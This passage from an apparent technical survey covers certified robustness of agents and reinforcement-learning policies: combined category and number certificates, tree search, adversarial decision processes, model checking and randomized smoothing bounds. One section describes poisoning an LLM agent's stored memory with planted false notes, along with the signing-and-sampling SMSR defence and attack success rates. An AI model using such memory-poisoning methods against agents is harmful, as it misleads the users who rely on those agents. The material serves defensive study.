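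In their example, an agent proposes to approve a transaction with a score of 0.46, which is labelled as a credit-check score. The policy allows credit-check scores up to 0.60. The label could be out of date, and the score might come from a sanctions screen, where the limit is 0.52. The score may also have drifted by up to 0.10.

- If only the score is wrong, it is at most 0.56, which is below 0.60.
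- If only the label is wrong, the score is still 0.46, which is below 0.52.
- If both are wrong, the score can be 0.56 with a limit of 0.52, and the approval is unsafe.

Two separate certificates, one for the categories and one for the numbers, would both pass this transaction. Delattre and colleagues prove that such certificates do not combine in general. In this example, the pair fails to cover simultaneous changes to categories and numbers for every score above 0.42 and up to 0.50. The same problem arises for any policy that takes both a switch and a continuous sensor reading as input, if the switch changes how the reading should be used.

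CAGE lists every permitted combination of categories (8 to 18 when one error is allowed) and tries to certify the action over the whole range of numbers for each. It allows the action only if every case passes, and otherwise sends the decision to a person. If the rules are written as a program of linear limits, the check is exact and the guarantee is sound. If a network has learned the rules from examples, CAGE can use a Lipschitz bound or Gaussian smoothing, but the certificate covers only the network's behavior, not whether it learned the rules correctly.

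The guarantee also depends on the drift budget. Delattre and colleagues set it at the 95th percentile of the errors that remained after validation in their fault tests, so about one in twenty of those errors exceeded it. The budget does not cover fabricated records or compromised services.

### Reading stored memories

Some agents save notes from past conversations and retrieve them for later questions, possibly from other users. An attacker can plant a false note for the agent to retrieve later. Sharma (2026) argues in *SMSR* that no deterministic filter that examines only the content can guarantee protection, because an attacker can write a fluent, relevant note that passes it. This argument holds only if the filter lets some such notes through, since a filter that rejects every note would block the attack but also make the memory useless.

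The first part of Sharma's defence attaches a cryptographic signature to every note that arrives through the normal route, and the agent ignores notes without a valid one. In tests, this reduced the success rate of unsigned attacks from 93–100% to zero. Signing does not stop a legitimate user from planting a false note through the normal route.

For that case, SMSR applies masking to the memory. It retrieves $m$ relevant notes, gives the model a random $k$ of them, and repeats this several times. A judge model labels each answer correct, malicious or neither, and the most common label wins. Sharma counts labels instead of exact text because correct answers vary in wording, so a few identical malicious answers could outnumber any single wording of the correct one.

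If one of 20 notes is false and each sample shows five, a sample contains the false note with probability 0.25. The proof assumes that every such sample produces a malicious answer, so the bound on the attack's success rate is the probability that at least three of five samples contain the note, which is 10.4%. Sharma measured a success rate of 8.0% in 450 trials. In a store of 11 notes, the bound was 41.5% and the measured rate was 37.8%.

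Unlike LLMCert-T's bound, this one holds for any wording of the false note, because the probability comes from the defence's own random samples. It assumes that the judge labels answers correctly and that clean samples never produce the malicious answer. Two malicious labels, two correct ones and one "neither" produce a tie that the formula does not count, so the bound also requires that the defence not resolve this tie in the attacker's favour.

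The bound weakens quickly as the attacker adds notes. It is 40% with two false notes among the 20, and 68% with three. With three, most samples contain at least one false note, and taking more samples makes a malicious majority more likely.

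## Certifying outcomes by enumerating finite possibilities

In a deterministic environment with finitely many actions, an adversary can produce only finitely many different episodes from a given start, so one can simulate them all and take the lowest return as a certificate. Wu and colleagues take this approach in LoRE, one of two algorithms in CROP that certify the return of a whole episode. LoRE uses the radii of single decisions to rule out most of the episodes without simulating them.

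### From radii to a tree

A per-state radius gives the perturbation size below which the smoothed policy keeps its best action. For larger perturbations, the search also needs a list of the actions that become possible. Let $q_1 \ge q_2 \ge \dots$ be the smoothed scores in order, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the perturbation is smaller than

$$r^k = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_{k+1})\right),$$

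the policy can take only one of its $k$ highest-scoring actions. The proof is the one for a single radius, with the action ranked $k+1$ in place of the runner-up. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, $r^1$ is 0.029 and $r^2$ is 0.068. A budget of 0.05 therefore allows the best two actions but not the third.

LoRE starts at a fixed initial state with a budget of zero and simulates the episode. At each state it computes the radii, follows every action the current budget allows, and queues the others by the budget at which each becomes possible. When it has explored every branch, it records the lowest return. It then raises the budget to the next value in the queue, adds the new branch and everything that follows from it, and updates the lowest return. The tree can change only at the queued budgets, so the lowest return is a step function of the budget, known for every budget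 up to the point where the search stops.

In one example, the gridded cart starts in cell 2 with no wind, 10 steps to go and a real-valued position reading. A budget of 0.2 is enough to make every action possible in every cell, with two exceptions. The policy moves left off the track from cell −4 only at a budget of 0.3 or more, and right off the track from cell 4 only at 0.5 or more.

| Budget per step | Worst episode | Certified return |
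|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | The cart stays on the track | 10 |
| 0.3 to just below 0.5 | Seven moves left, off the track | 6 |
| 0.5 or more | Three moves right, off the track | 2 |

A budget of 0.2 can change every decision in this example, yet it can't cost the cart any reward.

Two shortcuts keep the tree small. If no reward is negative, the search can abandon a branch as soon as its return so far reaches the lowest complete return found, because that branch can no longer lower the bound. The search can also store states it has already explored. The example has 59,049 action sequences but only 90 combinations of a cell and a number of steps left. LoRE needs only a simulator that can return to an earlier state, not a written transition rule.

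### What the search certified

Wu and colleagues ran LoRE for 200 steps of Freeway and Pong, but for only 10 steps of cart-pole and of Highway, a driving simulator with five actions such as changing lane and slowing down. Cart-pole and Highway give a reward at almost every step, so the search can discard few branches early. The certificates therefore cover only part of an episode, which can last up to 200 steps in cart-pole and 30 in Highway. Run times ranged from a few hours to four or five days.

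An agent can score only a few points in 200 steps of Freeway. RadialRL, a training method that penalizes the worst loss found by bound propagation, gave the best certificates for this game. With a budget of 1.2 per step in the $\ell_2$ norm, its network was guaranteed to score at least 2 points with $\sigma = 0.75$ and at least 1 with $\sigma = 1$. More noise can support a larger budget, but it can also lower the return. With a budget of 0.001, the network that Zhang and colleagues trained with bound propagation was guaranteed at least 3 points with $\sigma = 0.005$ but only 1 with much more noise.

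In Pong, the bounds were above zero only for small budgets and little noise. Wu and colleagues also changed one game's reward so that losing a ball carries no penalty, which allows the search to discard branches early. They identify the game as Freeway, but their description fits Pong. If it was Pong, the bound includes only points won, so a policy could have a positive certificate and still lose the game.

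For many budgets, the certified return equalled the return under a gradient-based attack from the same start. The true worst case lies between the two, so when they were equal, the certified return was exact. In Highway, a clear gap remained for some networks at high noise levels, which could be due to a weak attack or a loose bound. Some networks scored the same under attack but had very different certificates.

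These bounds hold with much lower confidence than the 95% used for each state. Wu and colleagues draw fresh noise at every state and give the overall confidence as $(1-\alpha)^N$, where $N$ is the number of explored states at which the adversary can act. With $\alpha = 0.05$, this is 60% for 10 states and 0.004% for 200. They argue that $N$ is usually small because real attackers can alter only a few steps, but their threat model allows a change at every step.

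The remedy reduces accuracy only slightly. Three bounds at each of a million states, with a combined error probability of 5%, require a margin of about 3.0% of the score range, compared with 1.2% for a single bound. Computing time is the greater obstacle, because a million states would take 23 to 104 days at 2 to 9 seconds per state.

The certificate also covers only one starting state. Wu and colleagues use versions of the Atari games in which a seed set at the start of the episode fixes all the randomness, so a different seed requires a new search. COPA, which certifies policies against corrupted training data, uses the same kind of search.

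### Where the tree stops working

Random transitions multiply the number of branches. If ten of 20 steps are vulnerable and each of those has three possible actions, there are 59,049 branches. If wind may also either blow or not at each step, there are about 62 billion, because the wind splits the branches at all 20 steps, including those where the action is certain.

The lowest return is also the wrong summary for a random environment, because it lets the adversary choose the wind as well as the readings. A branch with wind at all 20 steps counts as much as any other, even though its probability is $10^{-20}$. The lowest return is still a valid lower bound on the expected return, but it can be far too low.

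A continuous action has infinitely many possible values, so they cannot all be enumerated. If false readings can move a motor command by up to 0.15 in either direction, each command in that range leads to a different next position. Rounding commands to the nearest 0.01 gives 31 values per step and about 800 trillion sequences over ten steps. Checking all of these sequences would certify only a policy that rounds its commands, unless a separate bound covers the values in between.

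### The adversary's own decision process

Random transitions cause no such growth when the state space is small enough to list and the transition probabilities are known. The cart's future depends only on where it is and how many steps remain, so one value for each combination can replace all the branches that lead to it.

Zhang and colleagues show that once the policy is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary Markov decision process. Its state is the true state $s$, its action is the false state $\hat{s}$ it reports, and its aim is to make the policy's return as low as possible. The worst expected return $V(s)$ satisfies

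$$V(s) = \min_{\hat{s}\in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a|\hat{s}) \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big],$$

where $B(s)$ is again the set of states the adversary may report, and the reward may now depend on the next state. The equation takes the minimum over the reports, which the adversary controls, and the average over the wind and the policy's own randomness, which it does not.

With a finite horizon, the calculation starts at the last step and works backwards. With an infinite horizon and $\gamma < 1$, it applies the right-hand side repeatedly to a starting guess, and each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. If the guess is below the true value in every state, every later estimate is too, so stopping early still gives a valid lower bound.

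Zhang and colleagues assume an adversary whose report depends only on the current state. That restriction is unnecessary here. By the standard theory of decision processes, an adversary facing a policy without memory gains nothing by remembering the past, though with a finite horizon it may need to know how many steps remain.

### Three states worked through

A cart runs on a track with two cells, the approach and the loading bay, with a drop beyond the bay. A step that ends in the approach earns 1, and a step that ends in the bay earns 2. A cart that goes over the drop enters a third state, "off", and earns nothing from then on. The policy moves right when it reads "approach" and stays when it reads "bay". After each action, wind pushes the cart one cell further right with probability 0.1. The adversary may report either cell.

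With one step left, the bay is worth $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$ if the report is true. If the adversary reports "approach", the cart drives off the end and earns 0. In the approach, a true report sends the cart into the bay, and the value is again 1.8. A false report makes the cart stay, and the value is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 2 = 1.1$. The false report gives the lower value in both cells, so the adversary lies in both.

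With two steps left, a lie in the approach leads to an expected return of

$$0.9\,(1 + 1.1) + 0.1\,(2 + 0) = 2.09,$$

but the truth leads to $0.9\,(2 + 0) = 1.8$. The adversary now does better to report the approach correctly, let the cart enter the bay, and lie there.

| Steps left | Either cell, no attack | Approach, worst case | Bay, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 1.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.42 | 1.80 | 0 |
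| 3 | 4.88 | 1.80 | 0 |

An attack that minimizes each step's reward separately would falsify the observation every time the cart is in the approach. Starting from there, the cart would still collect a total reward of 2.98 over three steps, well above the true worst case of 1.8. Testing with that attack alone would make the policy look more robust than it is.

The adversary cannot affect a policy that ignores its readings and always stays. This policy's expected return over three steps from the approach is 3.49. The first policy has a higher expected return without an attack, 4.88, but its guaranteed return is only 1.8.

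The same method can handle a budget for the whole episode by adding the number of remaining false reports to the state. In this example, an adversary limited to one false report does as much damage from the approach as one that may lie at every step.

For the nine-cell cart with 20 steps and at most three possible reports per cell, the calculation needs at most 540 evaluations, with or without wind. It also works with continuous readings if the states and actions are finite. Bound propagation or per-state radii then give a list of actions that a false reading might cause in each state, and the calculation takes the minimum over that list instead of over the readings. The list may include actions that no reading can cause, which can make the bound lower than necessary, but the bound remains valid.

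### Solving for the failure probability

Probabilistic model checking can compute how often the cart goes off, which an expected return of 1.8 does not show. A model checker takes a model of the environment and a formal requirement, such as "the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is below 0.1", and computes whether the requirement holds.

A fixed policy turns the decision process into a Markov chain, which has transition probabilities but no choices. Let $x(s)$ be the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state from $s$. It is 1 in unsafe states, and elsewhere

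$$x(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,\pi(s))\,x(s').$$

This gives one linear equation per state. If these equations have several solutions, the smallest non-negative one gives the failure probabilities. For example, if the cart can never leave a non-failure state $s$, its equation is $x(s) = x(s)$, which any number satisfies, but the probability of failure from $s$ is 0. With a deadline, one instead works backward from the last step, as before.

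*Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2025) describes how to build this chain for a neural network. The program starts at the initial state, queries the network for its action, and adds only the states that this action can lead to. It repeats the process for each new state, so it never builds parts of the environment that the policy cannot reach. The model checker Storm then solves the chain. Gross and Spieker rely on an earlier tool for this and use the verified states to study which neurons are active together. Their state variables are integers, and their policies are deterministic and have no memory.

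In the loading-bay example, the cart has a 10% chance of going off at each step, so without an attack it fails within three steps with probability $1 - 0.9^3 = 27.1\%$. To account for false readings, one adds every action that a permitted false reading could cause and solves for the highest failure probability, which is 100% here. Starting in the approach, the cart either goes off at the first step or enters the bay, where a false reading sends it off at the second.

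### When the probabilities are uncertain

The results so far require exact transition probabilities, and small errors in these grow over an episode. If a cart fails at each step with probability 0.01, it fails within 100 steps with probability $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$. If the probability per step is known only to lie between 0.005 and 0.02, the probability of failure within 100 steps ranges from 39% to 87%.

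An interval Markov chain has a range of possible probabilities for every transition. The worst combination in each state is easy to find without trying them all. Each possible next state starts with its minimum probability. The remaining probability goes to the next state with the lowest value until that state reaches its maximum, then to the one with the second-lowest value, and so on.

For example, let three next states have values of 0, 3 and 5, with probabilities in the ranges [0.05, 0.2], [0.2, 0.6] and [0.3, 0.7]. The minimum probabilities add up to 0.55, which leaves 0.45 to distribute. Filling the worst state first uses 0.15 of it, and the remaining 0.3 goes to the middle state. The final probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, which give a guaranteed value of 3.0. Filling the best state first gives the upper limit, 4.25.

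Repeating this at every state and step bounds the return or the failure probability of the whole chain. This method, called interval policy evaluation, treats the problem as a robust decision process in which an opponent picks the transition probabilities. It can also account for false readings by minimizing over both the reports and the probabilities at each step.

If the intervals come from data, the certificate is statistical. A cart that failed at 100 of 10,000 independent test steps has a failure chance per step between about 0.8% and 1.2%, with 95% confidence. Its chance of failing at least once in 100 steps is then between 56% and 71%.

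### How much sensor error a policy tolerates

For policies with only partial information about the state, *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* finds the largest error $\delta$ in the sensor model for which the loss of value stays within a set limit. In each state, the probability of each observation may change by up to $\delta$, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1.

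The policy needs a finite memory. For example, a cart might have a sensor that reports either "clear" or "edge" and is sometimes wrong. A cautious policy might move back only after two "edge" reports in a row. That policy has three memory nodes, for no recent warning, one warning, and two warnings. Each node specifies an action, and each observation determines the next node. The true state and the memory node together form the state of an ordinary Markov chain, whose size is roughly the number of true states times the number of nodes.

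A larger $\delta$ can never improve the worst case, so the algorithm can repeatedly halve the range from 0 to 1, checking each time whether the worst value is still acceptable. About 24 checks locate the largest acceptable $\delta$ to within $10^{-7}$.

The difficulty of each check depends on whether the sensor's error can vary over time. A "sticky" error is a fixed but unknown change in the sensor's probabilities for each state and action, while a "non-sticky" error may depend on everything that has happened so far. Non-sticky errors give an adversary more freedom but are easier to analyse, because the policy's future behaviour depends on the past only through its current memory node. Each node can therefore have its own worst-case probabilities, which interval policy evaluation finds quickly. A sticky error must be the same at every node, so the worst case can't be chosen separately for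 each one. The exact sticky problem has no polynomial-time solution unless P = NP.

A rover deciding whether to cross a patch of sand shows how sticky and non-sticky adversaries differ. The rover can cross if the grains are large and smooth or small and angular, and it measures size before texture. The grains are actually large and angular, so the rover would get stuck. If it measures the size correctly, it enters the sand when it misreads the texture as smooth. If it misreads the size as small, it enters when it correctly reads the texture as angular. A non-sticky adversary can make "smooth" more likely after the first size reading and "angular" more likely after the second, whereas a sticky adversary must use the same probabilities after both. For a 10% loss of value, the rover tolerates an error of 0.101 in the non-sticky case and 0.108 in the sticky case. The non-sticky tolerance is never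 larger, so it is also safe to use for the sticky problem.

The intervals must apply only to the sensor probabilities, because widening the products of the movement and sensor probabilities would also let the adversary change how the rover moves. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* avoids this by splitting each step in two, with exact probabilities for the movement and intervals for the observation that follows.

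As written, though, the construction widens the interval around the total probability of reaching each memory node by only $\delta$. If two observations lead to one node and two others lead to another, each of the four probabilities can change by $\delta$, so each total can shift by $2\delta$. The interval would then be too narrow and the certificate unsound. This problem does not arise when a measurement has only two possible results.

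### Tolerances for some standard problems

The paper tests the non-sticky method on three standard problems. In Tiger, a person listens at two doors to find out which one hides a tiger. In the baby problem, a carer decides whether to feed a baby after hearing whether it cries. In this version of RockSample, a rover moves on a 5 × 5 grid and examines three rocks from a distance. The table gives the largest permitted error for three levels of acceptable loss.

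| Problem | 5% loss | 25% loss | 85% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 0.003 | 0.015 | 0.047 |
| Baby | 0.027 | 0.141 | 0.498 |
| RockSample | 0.141 | 0.706 | Any error |

In Tiger, listening accuracy can fall only from the usual 85% to 84.7% before the loss exceeds 5%. In RockSample, no permitted sensor error reduces the value by more than 35%, because the rover can obtain the rest without relying on its sensor.

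Two policies that perform equally well can tolerate very different amounts of error. In a factory example, one policy is for a machine that measures parts with 99% accuracy, and the other is for a machine with about 90% accuracy. Both accept roughly 1 in 100 faulty parts. The policy for the less accurate machine can withstand much more measurement error before its rate of accepted faults exceeds a given limit, for limits up to about one half.

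All these tolerances assume that an observation with zero probability in the original model keeps zero probability. If the model has no blank readings, the analysis does not cover a sensor that goes blank, even with $\delta = 1$, and the policy may not specify what to do in that case.

### How large a problem the tools can handle

The largest non-sticky test in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* was RockSample on an 8 × 8 grid. It had 16,385 states and 47 memory nodes, which gave a two-step chain of 1.54 million states. The search took about 31 minutes on a desktop computer. The 7 × 7 version had about a quarter as many chain states and took just under six minutes.

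For sticky errors, the number of unknown sensor probabilities matters more than the number of states. The 7 × 7 grid had only two such probabilities that affected the result, and Storm needed about three and a half hours. A small version of Tiger with 12 states and eight such probabilities took under five minutes, but the next version, with 14 states and ten probabilities, used up the 23 gigabytes of memory available. The non-sticky method solved the 14-state version in about a hundredth of a second.

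A robot described by six variables with 10 values each has a million possible states, and with 100 values each it has a trillion. Marzari and colleagues identify this growth in the number of states as the main obstacle to verifying behaviour over many steps. Requirements written in temporal logic add more states, because the model must also track how much of the requirement the policy has met. Recurrent networks add more too, because they carry a list of real numbers from step to step. Some methods replace that list with a finite set of memory nodes, but the number of nodes can grow exponentially with the length of the list. Using a grid to represent a continuous state space leads to the same growth, and also requires a bound on how the system behaves between grid points.

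## Certifying the return with random noise

Smoothing a whole episode avoids listing its possible outcomes. At every step, the policy acts on its observation plus a fresh draw of Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. One runs many such episodes without an adversary, records the returns, and applies a theorem that bounds how far an adversary could shift their distribution.

This method needs neither the network's weights nor a model of the environment. Each step takes one run of the network, compared with 10,000 for LoAct. Each episode counts as one sample, so a single confidence level covers the whole return, however long the episode is. If the test episodes start from random states, the certificate covers that distribution of states, while LoRE's search covers only one starting state. As with any smoothing certificate, the policy must also add noise when deployed.

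### CROP's two bounds

CROP's algorithm for this purpose is called GRe. Wu and colleagues treat the return as a function of all the noise in an episode, which is one long vector with an entry for every input at every step. An adversary who shifts each observation by at most $\varepsilon$ moves the centre of this vector by at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{H}$ in the $\ell_2$ norm. If returns lie between $J_{\min}$ and $J_{\max}$, the expected return under attack is at least

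$$\mathbb{E}[G_{\text{noise}}] - (J_{\max}-J_{\min})\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{H}}{\sigma},$$

where $G_{\text{noise}}$ is the return with noise but no adversary. For percentiles, the theorem from the section on continuous actions applies. The $p$-th percentile of the return under attack is at least the $p'$-th percentile without an attack, where

$$p' = \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{H}}{\sigma}\right).$$

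With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ per step, $\sigma = 0.2$ and $H = 200$, the fraction $\varepsilon\sqrt{H}/\sigma$ is 0.707. Since $\Phi(-0.707) = 0.24$, the certified median is the 24th percentile of the sampled returns, before a small correction for sampling error. At $H = 2{,}000$ the fraction is 2.24, and the certified median falls to about the 1st percentile. If the policy wins 95% of its noisy games in both cases, the certificate at $H = 200$ guarantees that it wins at least half of its games under attack, but the certificate at $H = 2{,}000$ guarantees nothing because the 1st percentile is a loss.

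The expectation bound is weaker still. In the same example, it subtracts 56% of the range of returns at $H = 200$ and 178% at $H = 2{,}000$, where it is vacuous. Wu and colleagues consider it too loose for practical use. Halving the slope in their formula would still give a valid bound, but that bound would subtract 89% of the range at $H = 2{,}000$.

The number of sampled episodes also limits the percentile bound. With 10,000 episodes and 95% confidence, the lowest sampled return is a valid lower bound only for percentiles above about 0.03%. GRe therefore cannot certify any policy's median return once $\varepsilon\sqrt{H}$ exceeds about $3.4\sigma$.

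### Why longer episodes are harder

One of the two carts from the first section shows where the factor $\sqrt{H}$ comes from. It reads a wind gauge and moves to cancel the reported wind. Suppose there is no wind, and success means finishing to the left of some mark. Ignoring the motor's limit and the ends of the track, each error in a reading permanently shifts the cart's position by the same amount. After $H$ steps, the noise gives the position a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{H}$, and an adversary who adds $\varepsilon$ to every reading shifts it by $\varepsilon H$. The adversary's shift is therefore $\varepsilon\sqrt{H}/\sigma$ standard deviations, which is the quantity in the formula, so GRe's bound is exact for this cart.

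The other cart reads its position and moves halfway back to the centre, so old errors fade. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 0.2$, the same attack shifts its final position by only 0.09 standard deviations, however long the episode is, compared with 2.24 for the first cart at 2,000 steps. GRe would still give both carts the same certificate if their noisy returns had the same distribution, because it uses only that distribution.

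GRe's bound depends only on the $\ell_2$ norm of the perturbation over the whole episode, so at $H = 200$ it also covers a single reading that is off by $14\varepsilon$. If the episode were ten times longer, $\sigma$ would have to rise from 0.2 to 0.63 to keep the certified median at the 24th percentile, and few policies perform as well with three times as much noise.

### An adversary that reacts

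GRe's proof assumes that the adversary fixes all its perturbations before the episode begins, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it does not cover an adaptive attacker. This excludes even most ordinary attacks, because an attack usually computes the false reading from the current state, which depends on earlier noise through the policy's earlier actions. The gradient attack that Wu and colleagues use to test their bounds is adaptive in this sense.

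Suppose an episode has two steps, and the adversary leaves the first reading alone. The adversary can tell from the policy's first action whether the noise on that reading was positive or negative, and it then shifts the second reading in the same direction. On a plot of the two noisy readings, half of the Gaussian cloud has moved up and the other half down. Moving the cloud's centre cannot produce this distribution, so the standard comparison between two Gaussians with different centres does not apply.

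Kumar and colleagues prove that the same bound holds anyway. Their method, policy smoothing, adds noise in the same way as GRe but gives the adversary one $\ell_2$ budget $B$ for the whole episode. Let "success" be any event that the record of the episode determines, such as a return of at least 15. If success has probability at least $p$ under noise alone, its probability under attack is at least

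$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{B}{\sigma}\right).$$

The proof rests on what they call the adaptive Neyman–Pearson lemma, and it goes as follows.

1. Remove any randomness from the adversary. An adversary that flips coins is a mixture of deterministic ones, and at least one of these does as much damage as the mixture.
2. Compare the probability density of a complete episode with and without the attack. Let $\eta_t$ be the noise plus the perturbation $\delta_t$ at step $t$. Given the same history, the environment and the policy respond to $\eta_t$ in the same way in both cases, so all their probabilities cancel. The ratio of the two densities is
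$$\exp\!\left(\sum_t \frac{2\,\eta_t\cdot\delta_t - \|\delta_t\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$
where $\delta_t$ may depend on everything before the noise at step $t$.
3. Let the adversary spend any unused budget at the last step. This can only lower the worst-case probability of success.
4. Work backwards from the last step. Gaussian noise spreads equally in all directions, so only the length of the last perturbation matters, and we can point it along the first coordinate. Its length is the remaining budget, which the adversary fixed when it chose the previous perturbation, before the noise at that step. Given the history up to then, the last two perturbations therefore amount to one fixed shift of a larger Gaussian. Rotating that shift moves all of it into the earlier step without changing the worst-case probability. Repeating this moves the whole budget into one coordinate of the first observation.
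5. The remaining problem compares two one-dimensional Gaussians whose centres are $B$ apart, which gives the formula.

If a policy succeeds under noise with probability at least 95% and the episode budget $B$ equals $\sigma$, then it succeeds under attack with probability at least 74%, because $\Phi^{-1}(0.95) - 1 = 0.645$ and $\Phi(0.645) \approx 0.74$. With a budget of $2\sigma$, the guarantee drops to 36%. The 95% must be a lower confidence limit on the probability of success under noise. If the policy succeeds in exactly 95% of 10,000 test episodes, that limit is about 94.6% and the guarantee at $B=\sigma$ is 73%.

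The fourth step shows only that no adaptive strategy can do more damage than attacking the first observation does in its own worst case. This attack isn't always the best strategy. In Pong, for example, the first frame hardly matters. The worst case is a one-step game in which the policy succeeds if the first coordinate of its noisy observation is below a threshold. Kumar and colleagues use this game to show that the bound is tight, so a stronger guarantee requires some knowledge of the policy or the environment.

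With $B = \varepsilon\sqrt{H}$, the theorem also extends GRe's percentile bound to adaptive adversaries, with a different proof but the same certified number.

The policy must add its noise after the adversary has acted, because the proof does not cover an adversary who sees the current noise before choosing a perturbation. Many policies also use several recent frames at once. For these, Kumar and colleagues draw noise once per frame and keep it for as long as the frame stays in memory. They assume that the adversary can alter a frame only when it first arrives. If the policy drew new noise each time it reread a frame, it could average some of the noise away, and the bound would no longer hold as stated.

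### From success rates to expected returns

An expected return is a sum of success rates. If no return is negative and the possible values are $r_1 < r_2 < \dots$, with $r_0 = 0$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[G] = \sum_i (r_i - r_{i-1})\,\mathbb{P}[G \ge r_i].$$

Kumar and colleagues bound each probability in the sum separately. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives lower bounds that hold for all of them together at a single confidence level. Each bound is the observed share minus a margin of $\sqrt{\ln(2/\alpha)/2m}$, which is 1.4 percentage points for 10,000 episodes and 95% confidence.

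Suppose a cart's return under noise is 20 in 80% of episodes, 10 in 15% and 0 in 5%, for an average of 17.5. With $B = \sigma$, an attack can reduce the probability of earning at least 10 from 95% to no lower than 74%, and the probability of earning 20 from 80% to no lower than 44%. The expected return under attack is therefore at least $10 \times 0.740 + 10 \times 0.437 = 11.8$. The table compares this with other bounds for the same cart, all without sampling error.

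| Method | Guarantee at $B = \sigma$ |
|---|---|
| GRe, expectation | Mean of at least 1.5 |
| Gaussian comparison applied to the mean | Mean of at least 11.2 |
| Success rates at each return | Mean of at least 11.8 |
| GRe, median | Median of at least 10 |

### Cartpole, Mountain Car and Pong

Actions do not appear in the theorem, so Kumar and colleagues could use it unchanged for both discrete and continuous ones. They tested a Q-network on the pole-balancing task Cartpole and a DDPG policy on Mountain Car, where the action is the acceleration of an underpowered car that must climb a hill. They removed Mountain Car's usual penalty for using fuel, so the return was 1 if the car reached its destination within 999 steps and 0 otherwise. They also tested Freeway and a version of Pong that ends after one point, which takes about 100 steps. They computed each certificate from 10,000 episodes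 at 95% confidence.

In Cartpole and one-point Pong, the certified return of the smoothed policy was higher than the return an unprotected policy achieved under attack. Kumar and colleagues do not report this result for Mountain Car or Freeway. Their attack used its budget only on steps where the Q-network predicted that a wrong action would greatly reduce the return. Under a modified version of this attack, the smoothed policies performed much better than their certificates guaranteed. Either the bounds were loose for these policies or the attack was weak, and Kumar and colleagues could not determine which.

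The formula limits the certified return of any policy in these tests. A Cartpole policy that scored the maximum of 200 in all 10,000 noisy episodes would have a certified return of about 177 at $B = \sigma$ and 117 at $B = 2\sigma$. Mountain Car has only one success rate to estimate, so a binomial confidence limit, which is tighter, is enough. A policy that succeeded in every noisy episode there would be guaranteed to succeed in 99% of episodes at $B = \sigma$ and 92% at $B = 2\sigma$. But over 999 steps, an episode budget of $\sigma$ allows a steady error of only about $0.03\sigma$ per step.

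The certificates were of no use in a full game of Pong, which lasts until one side has 21 points. Kumar and colleagues explain that their bound allows for environments where one perturbation affects all later rewards. In Pong, little carries over from one point to the next, so an adversary must attack each point separately. The budget needed to reduce the average score thus grows with the square root of the number of points, but the policy's tolerance for noise does not grow.

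### Divergences and other norms

ReCePS takes a different approach to the same problem. Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, in *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning*, compare the distribution of whole episodes under noise, $p$, with their distribution under attack, $q$. They measure the difference with an $f$-divergence,

$$D_f(q\|p) = \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[f\!\left(\frac{q}{p}\right)\right],$$

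where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1) = 0$. The perturbation budget sets a limit $\epsilon_D$ on this divergence, and the certificate is the lowest expected return of any distribution within the limit.

Searching over all distributions is impractical, but convex duality reduces the problem to a search over two numbers, $\nu$ and $\eta$. In an equivalent form of their result, the lowest expected return is

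$$\max_{\nu>0,\ \eta}\ \left\{\eta - \nu\,\epsilon_D - \nu\,\mathbb{E}_p\!\left[f^*\!\left(\frac{\eta - G}{\nu}\right)\right]\right\},$$

where $f^*(y)$ is the maximum of $xy - f(x)$ over $x \ge 0$. The expectation involves only episodes without an adversary, so sampling can estimate it. Mu and colleagues use 1,000 episodes to choose $\nu$ and $\eta$, then 10,000 new ones to compute the bound with 99% confidence. Any choice of the two numbers gives a valid bound, so a poor search makes the certificate weaker but not false.

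If the total variation distance is at most $t$, the worst attack lowers the fraction $t$ of episodes with the highest returns to the minimum return. For the cart with an average return of 17.5, $B = \sigma$ allows a distance of 0.383. Lowering the return from 20 to 0 in that fraction of episodes reduces the average to 9.8, a weaker bound than the 11.8 from success rates.

For $\ell_2$ budgets, Mu and colleagues use the hockey-stick divergence, which measures how far the probability of any event under an attack can exceed $\lambda$ times its probability without the attack. They tune $\lambda$ to get the best bound. They use the reduction by Kumar and colleagues to move the whole budget into the first step, so the certificate covers adaptive adversaries.

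Mu and colleagues report higher certified returns than policy smoothing, especially in Freeway. The optimization cannot explain this if policy smoothing uses every possible return as a threshold. For any distribution of returns, there is a one-step game that produces it under noise and whose return decreases as the first noisy coordinate increases. Shifting that coordinate by $B$ lowers the success rate at every threshold to the limit in the formula by Kumar and colleagues. A valid method that uses only the sampled returns therefore cannot guarantee more, except by handling sampling error differently.

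This gives a quick check on any such certificate. Even if all 10,000 noisy episodes earned the maximum return, the guarantee at $B = 6\sigma$ would be less than 1% of the way from the lowest possible return to the highest. The Freeway tests of Mu and colleagues include $\sigma = 0.03$ with budgets up to 0.4, which is more than $13\sigma$.

The extension to other norms also adds less than it seems to. Mu and colleagues certify $\ell_1$ budgets with total variation distance, but an $\ell_2$ certificate already covers an $\ell_1$ budget of the same size, because a perturbation's $\ell_2$ length is never greater than its $\ell_1$ length. Total variation is also the hockey-stick divergence with $\lambda = 1$, so with Gaussian noise the $\ell_1$ bound cannot be better than the $\ell_2$ bound with the best $\lambda$. The bound they print for the distance, $2\Phi(\epsilon/2\sigma^2 - 1)$, must be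 a misprint, because it gives 0.32 for a budget of zero, where the distance should be zero. Li and colleagues prove the correct version, $2\Phi(\epsilon/2\sigma) - 1$.

### Counting changed actions

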